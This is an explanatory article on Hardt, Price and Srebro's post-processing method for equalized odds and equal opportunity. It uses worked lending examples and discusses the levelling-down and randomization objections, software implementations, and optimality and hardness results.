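# Equal opportunity by post-processing: what Hardt, Price and Srebro's method corrects and why it does not certify fairness

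## The problem and the two fairness criteria

Equalized odds and equal opportunity are statistical criteria for judging whether a system that makes predictions about people treats groups, such as races or sexes, alike. Both compare how often the system makes mistakes in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed them in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), along with a post-processing method that changes a trained model's outputs, without retraining it, until the error rates match.

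Hardt, Price and Srebro's running example is a lender that has records of past borrowers and wants to predict which new applicants will repay. The *target variable*, Y, is 1 if the applicant repays (the favourable outcome) and 0 if the applicant defaults. A trained model uses an applicant's features, such as income or payment history, to compute a *score*, R, and a higher score means that repayment is more likely. FICO scores, which American lenders use widely, are one example and run from 300 to 850. The lender picks a *threshold* and lends to everyone whose score is above it. The resulting decision, Ŷ, is 1 if the applicant gets a loan. The *protected attribute*, A, is the group membership, such as race or sex, on which the decision should not discriminate.

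In an invented example, 1,000 people apply from group 0, of whom 700 would repay, and 500 apply from group 1, of whom 250 would repay. The *base rate*, the share of a group for whom Y = 1, is then 70% in group 0 and 50% in group 1. The lender can err by refusing people who would have repaid or by lending to people who default. The *true positive rate* is the share of repayers who get a loan, and the *false positive rate* is the share of defaulters who get one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

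The rates can differ between groups without anyone intending it. In *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, the blog post that announced the method, Hardt (2016) describes a group on which the lender has little data and whose members differ from the general population in ways that matter for the prediction. Predictions about that group will probably be worse, and the lender may mark too many members who pay back their loans as high risk.

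### Why leaving out the protected attribute fails

The obvious remedy, deleting A from the data, leaves in other features that carry the same information. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, calls this remedy the folk theory of fair machine learning, and rates it the easiest check to carry out and the hardest to defend. Where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, a ZIP code partly indicates race. If ZIP codes also help to predict repayment, a model will use that information about race whether or not its data has a column for it.

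Such stand-ins are called redundant encodings. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) cite an informal study that could predict whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting his own answer from his profile would have hidden very little. They also cite redlining, the practice of denying financial services to neighbourhoods whose residents are mostly poor or people of colour, as a well-known example. TechRadar's *Computer algorithms can be as biased as humans* describes a test for redundant encodings from Suresh Venkatasubramanian's team at the University of Utah, in which the researchers try to predict race or gender from the remaining data. If the prediction succeeds, there is a potential bias problem.

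Ignoring group membership, A, can also cause errors. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer who doesn't know this and selects for economics will pick the wrong people from the minority. Knowing each applicant's group would prevent the mistake, so the 2016 method uses A explicitly when it adjusts decisions.

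### The objections to demographic parity

If ignoring A fails, one could instead require that the decisions come out even. *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires all groups to get the positive decision at the same rate:

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 0} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 1}

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) calls demographic parity perhaps the most common group metric. It is appealing because, when decisions satisfy it, learning that someone got a loan reveals nothing about that person's group. Dwork and colleagues nevertheless argued that it is inadequate as a notion of fairness, and Hardt and colleagues built on their argument and made two objections.

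One problem with demographic parity is that it permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in another. Suppose a lender studies group 0 closely and lends to 500 of its 1,000 applicants, and all 500 repay. In group 1 it picks 250 of the 500 applicants at random. Half of each group gets a loan, so demographic parity holds. But about 125 of the loans in group 1 go to people who will default, and about 125 people who would have repaid are refused. A malicious lender could do this on purpose, to build up a bad record for group 1 and justify refusing its members later. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and mention a milder version in hiring, where firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. Hardt and colleagues note that the pattern can also arise without malice, when the lender has little or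 no training data on one group.

The other objection is that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. A lender who knew who would repay would lend to the 700 repayers in group 0 and the 250 in group 1, which is 70% of one group and 50% of the other. To bring both rates to 60%, the lender would have to turn away 100 people in group 0 who would repay and lend to 50 in group 1 who would not. In the blog post, Hardt gives a medical example. Heart failure is substantially more common in men than in women, so it would be undesirable to make predictions of heart failure uncorrelated with sex.

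I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶ ̶w̶o̶r̶t̶h̶

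## How the correction is computed

Equalized odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to match across groups, while equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues takes the output of any existing model and the applicant's group, adds a random draw where necessary, and returns a new decision, Ỹ. They call such a rule a *derived predictor*. Income, payment history and other features affect the new decision only through the model's output.

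### Starting from a yes/no predictor

Suppose the model outputs only yes or no. It has one false positive rate and one true positive rate in each group, so each group is a point on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. A perfect predictor would put every group at (0, 1), the top left corner. Equalized odds holds when the groups' points coincide, and equal opportunity holds when they are at the same height.

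Within one group, a derived predictor can respond only to the model's yes or no. Two probabilities therefore describe it completely: p, the chance that someone with a yes gets the loan, and q, the chance that someone with a no gets it. If the model's original false positive rate in the group is F and its true positive rate is T, the new rates are

F′ = p × F + q × (1 − F)

T′ = p × T + q × (1 − T)

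If p and q are both 0, the lender refuses everyone and the group is at (0, 0). If both are 1, the lender accepts everyone and the group is at (1, 1). With p = 1 and q = 0 the lender follows the model, and with p = 0 and q = 1 it does the opposite. These four settings give the corners of a four-sided region. Hardt and colleagues prove that a derived predictor can reach every point in the region and no point outside it. The lender can therefore trade one kind of error for the other, or add errors of both kinds, but cannot get more information about an applicant than the model's output contains.

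Choosing among the reachable points requires a view of what errors cost. If a loan to a defaulter costs c, a refusal of a repayer costs m, and the group's base rate is b, the expected cost per applicant is

c × (1 − b) × F′ + m × b × (1 − T′)

With two groups there are four probabilities to choose, a p and a q for each. The expected loss is a weighted sum of those four numbers plus a constant, and the fairness condition requires certain weighted sums to be equal. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. A solution always exists, since refusing everyone satisfies both criteria, though it incurs a loss. Hardt and colleagues note that the argument extends directly to more than two groups, and each extra group adds two probabilities.

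### A worked example

Suppose two groups each have 1,200 applicants, 600 repayers and 600 defaulters, and both kinds of error count equally. The model's false positive and true positive rates are (0.2, 0.8) for group 0 and (0.3, 0.7) for group 1. In group 0 it accepts 480 repayers and 120 defaulters, so its error rate is 20%. In group 1 it accepts 420 repayers and 180 defaulters, so its error rate is 30%.

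For equalized odds, both groups must end up at the same point. Group 1's region lies entirely inside group 0's, because the model is less accurate for group 1, so the common point has to be one that group 1 can reach. The cheapest is (0.3, 0.7), where group 1 already is. Moving group 0 there means solving two equations:

0.2p + 0.8q = 0.3

0.8p + 0.2q = 0.7

The solution is p = 5/6 and q = 1/6, so the lender accepts five in six of the group 0 applicants with a yes and one in six of those with a no. Of the 480 repayers with a yes, 400 still get a loan, and 20 of the 120 repayers with a no now get one, which makes 420, or 70% of the group's repayers. Among the defaulters, 100 of the 120 with a yes and 80 of the 480 with a no get a loan, which makes 180, or 30%. Group 0's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, and the decisions for group 1 do not change.

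Equal opportunity allows a correction with fewer errors. The lender still lowers group 0's true positive rate to 0.7, but by accepting seven in eight of the applicants with a yes and none of those with a no. This puts group 0 at (0.175, 0.7), with 420 repayers and 105 defaulters accepted and an error rate of 23.75% for the group. The gap between the groups' false positive rates grows from 0.1 before the correction to 0.125 (0.175 against 0.3), which equal opportunity permits.

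The lender could instead have left group 0's decisions unchanged and raised group 1's true positive rate to 0.8. Accepting a third of all rejected applicants in group 1 would add 60 of its 180 rejected repayers, but also 140 defaulters. This is too expensive if both kinds of error cost the same. If refusing a repayer costs twice as much as lending to a defaulter, it becomes the optimal correction.

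| Rule | Group 0: repayers / defaulters accepted | Group 1: repayers / defaulters accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 480 / 120 | 420 / 180 | 600 |
| Equalized odds | 420 / 180 | 420 / 180 | 720 |
| Equal opportunity, equal costs | 420 / 105 | 420 / 180 | 645 |
| Equal opportunity, refusals cost double | 480 / 120 | 480 / 320 | 680 |

Raising group 1 instead of lowering group 0 gives loans to 120 more repayers and 155 more defaulters across the two groups. It is therefore the better choice when refusing a repayer costs more than 155/120, or about 1.3, times as much as lending to a defaulter. Under equalized odds, the best choice in this example doesn't switch in this way. Unless it is best to lend to everyone or to no one, the optimum is to lower group 0 to (0.3, 0.7) whatever the costs, because group 1 cannot reach a better point.

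The correction therefore depends on whose costs go into the calculation. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the 2016 paper by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, describes a hypothetical bank that earns $300 when a borrower repays and loses $700 on a default. With those figures, the bank in the example above would make $60,000 on group 0 and break even on group 1. Lowering group 0 to meet equal opportunity would cost the bank $7,500, while raising group 1 would cost it $80,000. Under equalized odds at (0.3, 0.7), it would break even on both groups. A bank that uses its own profits to set the cost of errors will therefore lower group 0, and the algorithm does not prevent this.

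### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have long objected to egalitarianism because one can achieve equality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, bring this "levelling down" objection against the 2016 algorithm. The algorithm optimizes predictive performance subject to an equality constraint, and does not consider how well people fare in absolute terms. They argue that randomization makes this worse, since its purpose is to reduce performance to that of the worst-off group. In one of their examples, a model decides who gets preventive treatment for a deadly disease, and the treatment has severe side effects. Making the predictions less accurate for group A does not help the patients in group B.

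Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell make the objection to the field as a whole. In their view, researchers who equalize error rates do not carry out the measurement and analysis that could justify making some people worse off. They propose "levelling up" instead. If low true positive rates harm people, every group should have to reach a minimum rate, but the rates need not be equal. In the worked example, a minimum of 0.75 would leave group 0 at 0.8. The lender would accept one in six of the group 1 applicants whom the predictor rejects, adding 30 repayers and 70 defaulters. The groups' true positive rates would still differ by five percentage points.

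The example also shows that raising a group's rate does not always help the group. The model's information about group 1 has not improved, so most of the extra loans go to people who will default. In the lending scenario of Weerts and colleagues, a loan harms a borrower who cannot repay it. If that holds here, raising group 1's rate to 0.8 helps 60 of its members and hurts 140. Whether the group gains overall depends on how much a loan benefits those who repay and how much a default harms those who don't, and a lender's profit calculation includes neither.

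Weerts and colleagues themselves offer one reply to the objection, for cases where places are limited. If a firm can interview only so many candidates, turning down a qualified candidate from one group opens a place for somebody from a historically disadvantaged group, so the lowering can benefit that person. But this happens only if the firm gives them the place. In the worked example, equal opportunity with equal costs cuts the loans to group 0 from 600 to 525, and nobody gets the other 75 unless the lender adds a rule that reassigns them. Equalized odds frees no loans, because group 0 gets 600 both before and after the correction. It only makes the choice of recipients worse. The reply can therefore support some uses of equal opportunity, but it doesn't support equalized odds in this example.

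Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, answer Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell more directly. A theory of justice, they argue, describes how benefits should ideally go to individuals. Real systems always depart from that ideal, and group fairness criteria test whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups, which they call structural injustice. A minimum rate suits someone who thinks it is enough for, say, 80% of each group to get what they should, even if another group does much better. Someone who sees the remaining gap as a sign of structural injustice should still test for equality. They say that people can reasonably disagree about this, and concede that enforcing an equality test as a constraint risks levelling down. Their argument is therefore a better defence of measuring error rates than of randomizing group 0's loans.

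Hardt and colleagues defend the constraint on incentive grounds. When a model predicts badly for a small group, a lender without a fairness requirement loses little by treating that group badly. Under equalized odds, the lender's profits suffer until the model improves for everyone, and the lender, unlike the applicants, can collect better data. They describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker. The worked example only partly supports this, because the lender loses profit but 60 additional people in group 0 who would have repaid are also denied loans. Hardt and colleagues also advise using post-processing only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option, and in that situation the lender can't respond to the incentive. The argument works best for an ongoing requirement that a lender can meet in any way it likes,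 with post-processing as a stopgap.

### From decisions to scores

Many lenders have a score, which carries more information than a yes or no. Each threshold on the score gives a false positive rate and a true positive rate, which can be plotted as a point. As the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, the point moves from (0, 0), where nobody gets a loan, to (1, 1), where everybody does, and traces the *ROC curve* (for receiver operating characteristic). Drawing one curve per group shows how well the score predicts repayment in each. A lower curve means that the score is worse at telling that group's repayers from its defaulters, not that the group repays less often.

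If the groups' ROC curves coincide, and the same threshold gives the same point on each, any single threshold satisfies equalized odds. Usually the curves differ, and the lender has to consider a separate threshold for each group. Maximizing profit can also lead to separate thresholds, without any fairness constraint. In the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, a blue group and an orange group are equally likely to repay but have differently distributed scores. The most profitable choice sets a higher threshold for the blue group. A common threshold gives the orange group fewer loans and puts its members who would repay at a disadvantage.

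For equal opportunity, one fixed threshold per group is enough. The lender picks a target true positive rate and finds the threshold in each group that reaches it. This assumes that the ROC curves are continuous, so that a small change in the threshold never makes the rate jump. The assumption fails most severely for a yes/no predictor, which gives everyone one of only two "scores". The lender in the worked example therefore had to accept seven in eight of the applicants with a yes.

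The last step is to find the target true positive rate with the lowest loss. Hardt and colleagues show that the lowest loss achievable at each target is a convex function of the target, so its graph is shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips. The best target can therefore be found by *ternary search*, which computes the loss at two targets, a third and two thirds of the way along the range, and discards the part of the range between the target with the higher loss and the nearer end. In the worked example where both kinds of error count equally, a target of 1/3 produces about 936 errors and a target of 2/3 about 671, so the optimum cannot be below 1/3. Repeating the step on the remaining range narrows it towards 0.7. Each round keeps two thirds of the range, so after 20 rounds the remaining interval is about 0.0003 wide.

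Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the groups must have the same false positive rate as well as the same true positive rate. Fixed thresholds can achieve this only where the groups' ROC curves meet. The curves always meet at (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are useless, and may not meet anywhere else. Weerts and colleagues illustrate a case where the curves cross only at a high false positive rate, which is a poor choice if false positives are especially harmful.

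The solution is again to randomize, this time between two thresholds. Suppose that in group 0 a threshold of 720 gives the point (0.1, 0.5) and a threshold of 560 gives (0.5, 0.9). If the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant to decide which threshold applies, group 0 ends up halfway between these points, at (0.3, 0.7), which group 1 reaches with a fixed threshold. Applicants above 720 always get a loan, those below 560 never do, and those in between get one with probability 1/2. The coin therefore affects only the applicants between the two thresholds, who are 40% of group 0 in this example, whereas with the yes/no predictor everyone in the group faced a random draw.

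A lender can reach any point between a group's ROC curve and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by varying the two thresholds and the odds of the coin. Points below the diagonal are worse than guessing. Randomization also fills in any inward dips in the curve. Equalized odds is possible at any point that lies in this area for every group, and the best choice is on the upper left edge of the overlap. At each false positive rate, the group the score predicts worst has the lowest filled-in curve, and that curve limits the true positive rate for every group. Hardt and colleagues again use ternary search to find the point on this edge with the lowest expected loss. They also prove that a correction of this kind is close to the best possible when the original score is close to optimal.

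### Whether the coin tosses are acceptable

If a rejected applicant from group 0 asks why someone with the same score got a loan, the answer is that a random number generator picked the other person. Weerts and colleagues draw on work by Keren and Teigen to describe when people generally accept lotteries. One case is when the procedure needs to be unbiased, as in a military draft, but that does not apply here because the method randomizes for some groups and not for others. Another is when nobody can say which option is better.

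The argument from indecision has some merit, because the lender tosses the coin only for applicants with scores between the two thresholds, who could be regarded as borderline. Weerts and colleagues reply that a score in the middle of the scale need not mean an uncertain case. A model trained for accuracy can be badly calibrated, so that a score of 0.5 does not correspond to a 50% chance of repaying, and an overfitted model can have an erratic boundary between yes and no. The width of the band between the thresholds also has little to do with uncertainty, since the lender in the example above widens it until group 0's errors match group 1's, however clear the individual cases are.

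Weerts and colleagues argue against randomizing by citing the belief that a good decision needs explicit reasons. Randomizing treats identical people differently, makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable, and becomes less acceptable as the stakes rise. These problems are serious for a bank and more serious for a hospital. Equal opportunity on a continuous score avoids them, which is a practical reason to prefer it.

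One objection to separate fixed thresholds is that they hold groups to different standards. Weerts and colleagues discuss this objection in connection with demographic parity and answer it with an example from hiring. If biased managers mark down every member of one group by roughly the same amount, members of that group need more ability to pass a single threshold on the recorded scores, and a lower threshold for them would undo the bias. This answer holds only when the bias is roughly uniform within the group, and the usual algorithms choose thresholds by predictive performance without modelling any bias. Whether the law allows thresholds that depend on race or sex is a separate question.

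### Allowing a small gap

Much of the trouble comes from requiring exact equality. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) give a version of the method that lets the true positive rates of any two groups differ by at most a tolerance r, and likewise their false positive rates. With r = 0 this is ordinary equalized odds, and with r = 1 there is no constraint.

Exact equality is easy to compute because there is only one point to find. With a tolerance, each group has its own point, and the choices interact. Cruz and Hardt handle this with another linear program, whose variables are the false positive rate and true positive rate of every group. Each group's two rates must lie in the area that its own ROC curve allows, and every pair of groups must satisfy the two conditions on the gaps. The program minimizes the total cost of errors, computed from overall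 rates that weight each group by its share of the defaulters and of the repayers. A finite dataset gives a finite number of useful thresholds, so each group's area is a polygon and all the conditions are linear.

A small tolerance can make randomization unnecessary. Under exact equality, any group whose curve lies above the common point must operate below its curve, which requires randomly mixing thresholds. With some tolerance, the groups can use different points that are close together, each on the edge of its own area. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, r = 0.05 is enough for the best solution to need no randomization.

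For the lender to keep its original decisions, the tolerance has to be at least as large as the gap between the groups' rates. In the worked example with yes/no predictions, both rates differ by 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.1 is enough. A tolerance of 0.05 moves group 0 halfway, to (0.25, 0.75), and its error rate rises to 25% instead of 30%. The lender still has to randomize, accepting 11 in 12 of the applicants with a yes and 1 in 12 of those with a no. At this tolerance, up to five more of every 100 repayers may miss out in one group than in the other. For most purposes that seems a reasonable concession in exchange for decisions that a lender can explain.

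### What the method needs

To fit the correction, a lender needs records of each person's score (or the model's yes-or-no prediction), group, and actual outcome. To apply it to a new applicant, the lender needs only the score or prediction and the group. Neither step uses the model's input features, so a lender can correct scores bought from another company even if it cannot inspect the model.

The correction can be computed from aggregate records. For a yes/no predictor and two groups, eight counts are enough: the numbers of repayers and defaulters who got a yes and who got a no in each group. In the worked example, these are 480, 120, 120 and 480 for group 0 and 420, 180, 180 and 420 for group 1. Hardt and colleagues point out that one could therefore fit the correction under differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any individual.

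Hardt, Price and Srebro treat these proportions as known. They argue that samples give very accurate estimates when groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced. This is true of large lenders but less true of small groups. If the records contain only 50 repayers from group 1, an estimated true positive rate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.065, which is larger than the tolerance in Cruz and Hardt's example. The recorded outcomes must also be accurate. Weerts and colleagues borrow an example in which clerks are more lenient about repayment deadlines for men than for women, so women have more "late" payments on record. The method would equalize error rates measured against those records, leaving the bias in place.

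Group membership is often the hardest information to get. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing*, an entry in a catalogue of techniques, lists the need for it during deployment as a limitation, since the information may be unavailable or the law may forbid its use. The entry also cites work by Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern on how the method performs when group information is imperfect or noisy.

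### Software

Several free packages implement the method. The Python library Fairlearn has a class, ThresholdOptimizer, based on Hardt and colleagues' algorithm. IBM's AIF360 toolkit includes another implementation, and Cruz and Hardt published theirs as a package called error-parity.

The packages differ in how they handle tolerance for unequal rates between groups. In 2023 Cruz and Hardt observed that popular software lacked the relaxed version, which requires only approximate equality. They suggested the reason was that exact equality has a simple and efficient algorithm, while the relaxed problem is subtler. Fairlearn added a tolerance setting in version 0.13, but it does not work with equalized odds, the criterion for which random draws are the bigger problem. According to the Fairlearn user guide, ThresholdOptimizer satisfies the chosen criterion exactly, in many cases with significantly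 lower accuracy.

Error-parity supports a tolerance for equalized odds. In a demonstration on artificial data, socialfoundations' *Achieving equalized odds on synthetic data*, the corrected predictor is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for always giving the more common answer, and a gap in error rates of 5.1 percentage points remains. Its error rate of 17.44% is very close to the 17.48% that the linear program predicted. A companion demonstration, socialfoundations' *Achieving equalized odds on real-world ACS data (ACSIncome)*, corrects a model trained on US census income data and instead measures the gap as the straight-line distance between the groups' points on the ROC graph.

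The algorithm leaves the choice of constraint and objective to the user, but ThresholdOptimizer has defaults for both. It enforces demographic parity by default, so anyone who wants equal opportunity has to select "true_positive_rate_parity". The default objective is accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally. For equalized odds, the only alternative is balanced accuracy, which gives the true positive rate and the true negative rate equal weight. None of the listed objectives lets a user weight refusing a repayer twice as heavily as lending to a defaulter. In the worked example, a user who chose equal opportunity and kept the default objective would get the solution that lowers group 0.

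## Proofs about accuracy: when correcting afterwards is the best choice

A lender that corrects its decisions afterwards uses only the model's output and the applicant's group. How much accuracy it loses depends on the output. Hardt and colleagues (2016) prove that no accuracy is lost if the output is an ideal score. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the output is a yes/no prediction, the corrected prediction is sometimes no better than a coin toss, even when an accurate fair rule exists. Srebro co-wrote both papers, and their results are compatible because they concern different kinds of output.

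### The optimality theorem

The ideal score is the *Bayes-optimal score*, the true probability that Y = 1 given everything observed about a person, including their group. If 70% of all applicants with the same features and group repay, each of them has a score of 0.7.

The theorem applies to any *oblivious criterion*, meaning a test that depends only on outcomes, predictions and group membership (A), not on the features or causes. Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity are all oblivious. For any such criterion and any way of weighting errors, Hardt and colleagues prove that one can derive an optimal predictor from the Bayes-optimal score and A alone. No rule that meets the criterion has a lower expected loss, even if it uses every feature.

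To prove this, let f be any rule that meets the criterion. When an applicant from group a with score r arrives, a new rule draws a file at random from people in group a with score r and gives the applicant whatever decision f makes on that file. The new rule uses only the score, the group and a random draw, so it is a derived predictor. Because the score is the true probability of repaying, the rest of the applicant's file contains no further information about whether they will repay. Swapping files therefore leaves the joint distribution of decisions, groups and outcomes unchanged. The criterion and the expected loss depend only on this distribution, so the new rule meets the criterion and has the same loss as f.

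Suppose 100 applicants in group 1 have a score of 0.7, and f accepts the 60 who are salaried and refuses the 40 who are self-employed. On average, f accepts 42 repayers and 18 defaulters. Giving each of the 100 a 60% chance of a loan produces the same averages. Self-employed applicants have no chance of a loan under f and a 60% chance under the second rule, but both rules get the same result under any oblivious criterion.

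The rule in the proof randomizes, but equal opportunity, as before, usually needs only a fixed threshold for each group. The constraint works like a bonus for each repayer the lender accepts in one group and a penalty for each it accepts in the other. If both kinds of error cost 1 and the bonus is s, the lender should accept an applicant with score r when

r × (1 + s) ≥ 1 − r, which means r ≥ 1 / (2 + s)

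A bonus of 0.5 lowers a group's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, and a penalty of 1/3 raises it to 0.6. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives a general formula for how the fairness constraint shifts the usual threshold of 1/2. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) gives similar group thresholds for demographic parity, again assuming that the scores are continuously distributed. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result to several protected attributes. In that version, the shift depends on the probability that the applicant belongs to each group, which a lender can estimate when it does not know the group.

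### When the score is only close to ideal

No lender has the Bayes-optimal score, and Woodworth and colleagues point out that in general nobody can learn it from a finite amount of data. Hardt and colleagues therefore bound the loss from using an imperfect one. They measure the imperfection with the *conditional Kolmogorov distance*, d. Divide the applicants into four classes, the repayers and the defaulters in each group. For any cut-off, compare the share of a class above it on the lender's score, R, with the share above it on the ideal score, R*. The distance is the largest gap over all cut-offs and all four classes:

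d = max over a, y and t of | Pr{R > t | A = a, Y = y} − Pr{R* > t | A = a, Y = y} |

If the loss from any single error is at most 1, the best equalized odds predictor derived from R has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d higher than the best possible one. The same bound holds for equal opportunity. Replacing R* with R changes each group's true positive rate and false positive rate at a given cut-off by at most d, so the group's point on the ROC graph moves by at most √2 × d. The two groups' points may move in different directions, and bringing them back together can leave them as far as 2d from the ideal point. Converting that distance into a loss multiplies it by at most √2, which gives the bound of 2√2 × d.

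With d = 0.01, the bound allows at most 2.8 percentage points of extra error. With d = 0.18, it allows 51 points, which is no guarantee, because tossing a fair coin for every applicant satisfies equalized odds and is wrong only half the time.

Hardt and colleagues call closeness in this sense a rather weak requirement. The score can be wrong about many individuals as long as the distribution within each class is about right. The bound can also be too pessimistic. A score that ranks the members of each group in the ideal order has the same ROC curves as the ideal score and allows the same fair decisions, even if its numbers are far from the true probabilities. More seriously, a lender can't calculate d without knowing the ideal score. The bound is a good reason to improve a score, but a lender can't use it to check whether its present score is good enough.

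### How a yes/no prediction can fail

Woodworth and colleagues construct a case where correcting the most accurate yes/no predictor gives a useless result. Half of the applicants would repay. Group membership, A, matches the outcome, Y, for 90% of applicants, and another feature, X, matches it for 80%. X is wrong equally often in both groups. With 1,000 applicants, the numbers are:

| Group | Feature | Repayers | Defaulters | Probability of repaying |
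|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | X = 1 | 360 | 10 | 0.97 |
| A = 1 | X = 0 | 90 | 40 | 0.69 |
| A = 0 | X = 1 | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |
| A = 0 | X = 0 | 10 | 360 | 0.03 |

A model trained to make as few errors as possible predicts the more common outcome in each row. It predicts yes for everyone in group 1 and no for everyone in group 0, so its predictions don't depend on X, and it is wrong for 10% of applicants. Its true and false positive rates are both 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0.

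The correction now has only group membership to work with, and using it would violate equalized odds. Every rule it can return therefore gives all applicants the same chance of a loan, and the error rate is 50% whatever that chance is, because half of the applicants repay. Yet lending to everyone with X = 1 would accept 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds with an error rate of 20%. More data would not help, since the model already makes the best possible yes/no predictions.

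The theorem still holds, because it starts from the probabilities in the last column of the table. The yes/no model gives the same answer for 0.97 and 0.69, and the correction cannot recover the difference. A lender that kept the probabilities could set a threshold of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0, which would accept exactly the applicants with X = 1. By the theorem, the best fair rule derived from the probabilities is at least as good as any fair rule that uses the features directly. In this example, requiring fairness raises the error rate from 10% to 20%, and correcting the yes/no decision instead of the probabilities raises it from 20% to 50%.

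A lender should therefore correct the score before turning it into decisions. The loss used to train the score also matters. Woodworth and colleagues note that the positive result extends to models trained with any strictly convex loss, such as squared error. It fails for hinge loss, a common substitute for counting errors, which in this example again leads the model to predict A. The example is deliberately extreme, and experiments are needed to find out whether real data behave this way.

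### How a restricted model can fail

Keeping the score is not always enough, because in practice a learner chooses from a limited class of models to avoid overfitting a finite dataset. Woodworth and colleagues' other example uses the same population but allows only linear models with a single feature. The model with the lowest squared error, 0.09, uses A and gives a score of 0.9 to everyone in group 1 and 0.1 to everyone in group 0. This score again contains only group membership, so the best correction gives everyone 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. A model using X would give scores of 0.8 and 0.2, satisfy equalized odds and have a squared error of 0.16. The same thing happens if the class allows both features but limits the total size of their weights, a common way to prevent overfitting.

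Here the lender's score is far from ideal, with a conditional Kolmogorov distance of 0.8 from the four probabilities in the table. The near-optimality bound is therefore above 2, which is too large to rule anything out.

A score can be good enough without being Bayes-optimal. In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) compare the corrected predictor with the best fair model in a chosen class, rather than with the best possible fair model. They require the score to be *multicalibrated*, which roughly means that among people with the same score, the share who repay must match that score. This must hold within each group, among the people each model in the class would accept, and wherever these sets overlap. The score of 0.9 for group 1 fails this test, because 97% of those with X = 1 repay and only 69% of those with X = 0 do. Fixing such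 mismatches in both groups would produce the four probabilities in the table.

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that post-processing a multicalibrated score can match the accuracy of the best fair model in the class, up to a small approximation error. Learning the score takes about as much data and computation as training one fair model directly, and the lender can later tighten, loosen or replace the fairness criterion without retraining. They conclude that someone who wants equal error rates should not necessarily impose them during training. Their method also handles overlapping groups, such as those defined by race and by sex, with one parameter per group, while treating every combination as a separate group could require 1,024 thresholds for ten groups.

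Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (*Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, 2022) independently proved related results for a wider range of losses and constraints, including budgets, but they assume that groups do not overlap. Both results depend on data that represent the population. If the records leave out part of a group, the accuracy guarantee applies only to the people in the records.

### Imposing fairness during training

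The main alternative is to impose the fairness criterion while training the model, when all the features are available. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that for yes/no predictors, training this way is always at least as accurate as correcting afterwards, if both approaches minimize the same loss and use the true distribution. They show that correcting afterwards amounts to training under an extra restriction. Among members of a group who got the same original prediction, the corrected rule must accept the same share of repayers as of defaulters. In the 90%/80% example, the original prediction is yes for all of group 1, so the corrected rule must accept the same share of its 450 repayers as of its 50 defaulters. Training with X available lets the lender accept 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters.

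Tang and Zhang say that this complements the 2016 theorem, which concerns probabilities. With the Bayes-optimal score, correcting afterwards loses nothing.

Training uses a finite sample, so a model whose error rates match across groups in the sample may have unequal rates in the population. Woodworth and colleagues show that this gap can grow with the complexity of the class of models. To limit it, they split the data in half, use one half to train the most accurate model whose error rates are nearly equal, and use the other half to post-process that model. With two groups, post-processing has only four probabilities to estimate, so the remaining gap depends on the number of examples of the rarest combination of group and outcome rather than on the model's complexity. This gives the lender a reason to collect more data on small groups.

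They also prove that the correction adds little error if the model already nearly satisfies equalized odds. If the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates each differ by at most α, enforcing full equalized odds raises the error rate by at most α. In the earlier worked example with yes/no predictions, both gaps were 0.1, and the correction raised the overall error rate from 25% to 30%, half the increase the bound allows. In the 90%/80% example, both gaps are 1, so the bound allows any increase in error.

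The combined procedure is hard to compute because finding the model with the fewest errors under a fairness constraint is intractable for almost any interesting class. The usual workaround is to train linear models with hinge loss, which is usually fast, but Woodworth and colleagues prove that this fails in the worst case under equalized odds. It can take exponential time to find any predictor whose error rates differ by less than 1/8 between groups and whose hinge loss is within 1/8 of that of the best linear model whose yes/no decisions satisfy equalized odds. The result relies on a standard type of hardness assumption, here about random systems of logical equations called K-XOR formulas.

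The proof uses a classification problem already known to be hard as group 1 and adds a group 0 with only two kinds of people. It sets their proportions so that any accurate rule with nearly equal error rates must also predict well for group 1. A fast algorithm for fair learning would therefore solve the hard problem too. This result concerns the worst case, and approximate methods may still do well on ordinary data. It also doesn't make post-processing the better choice by default, because although the correction is fast, learning a score good enough to make it optimal may be just as hard.

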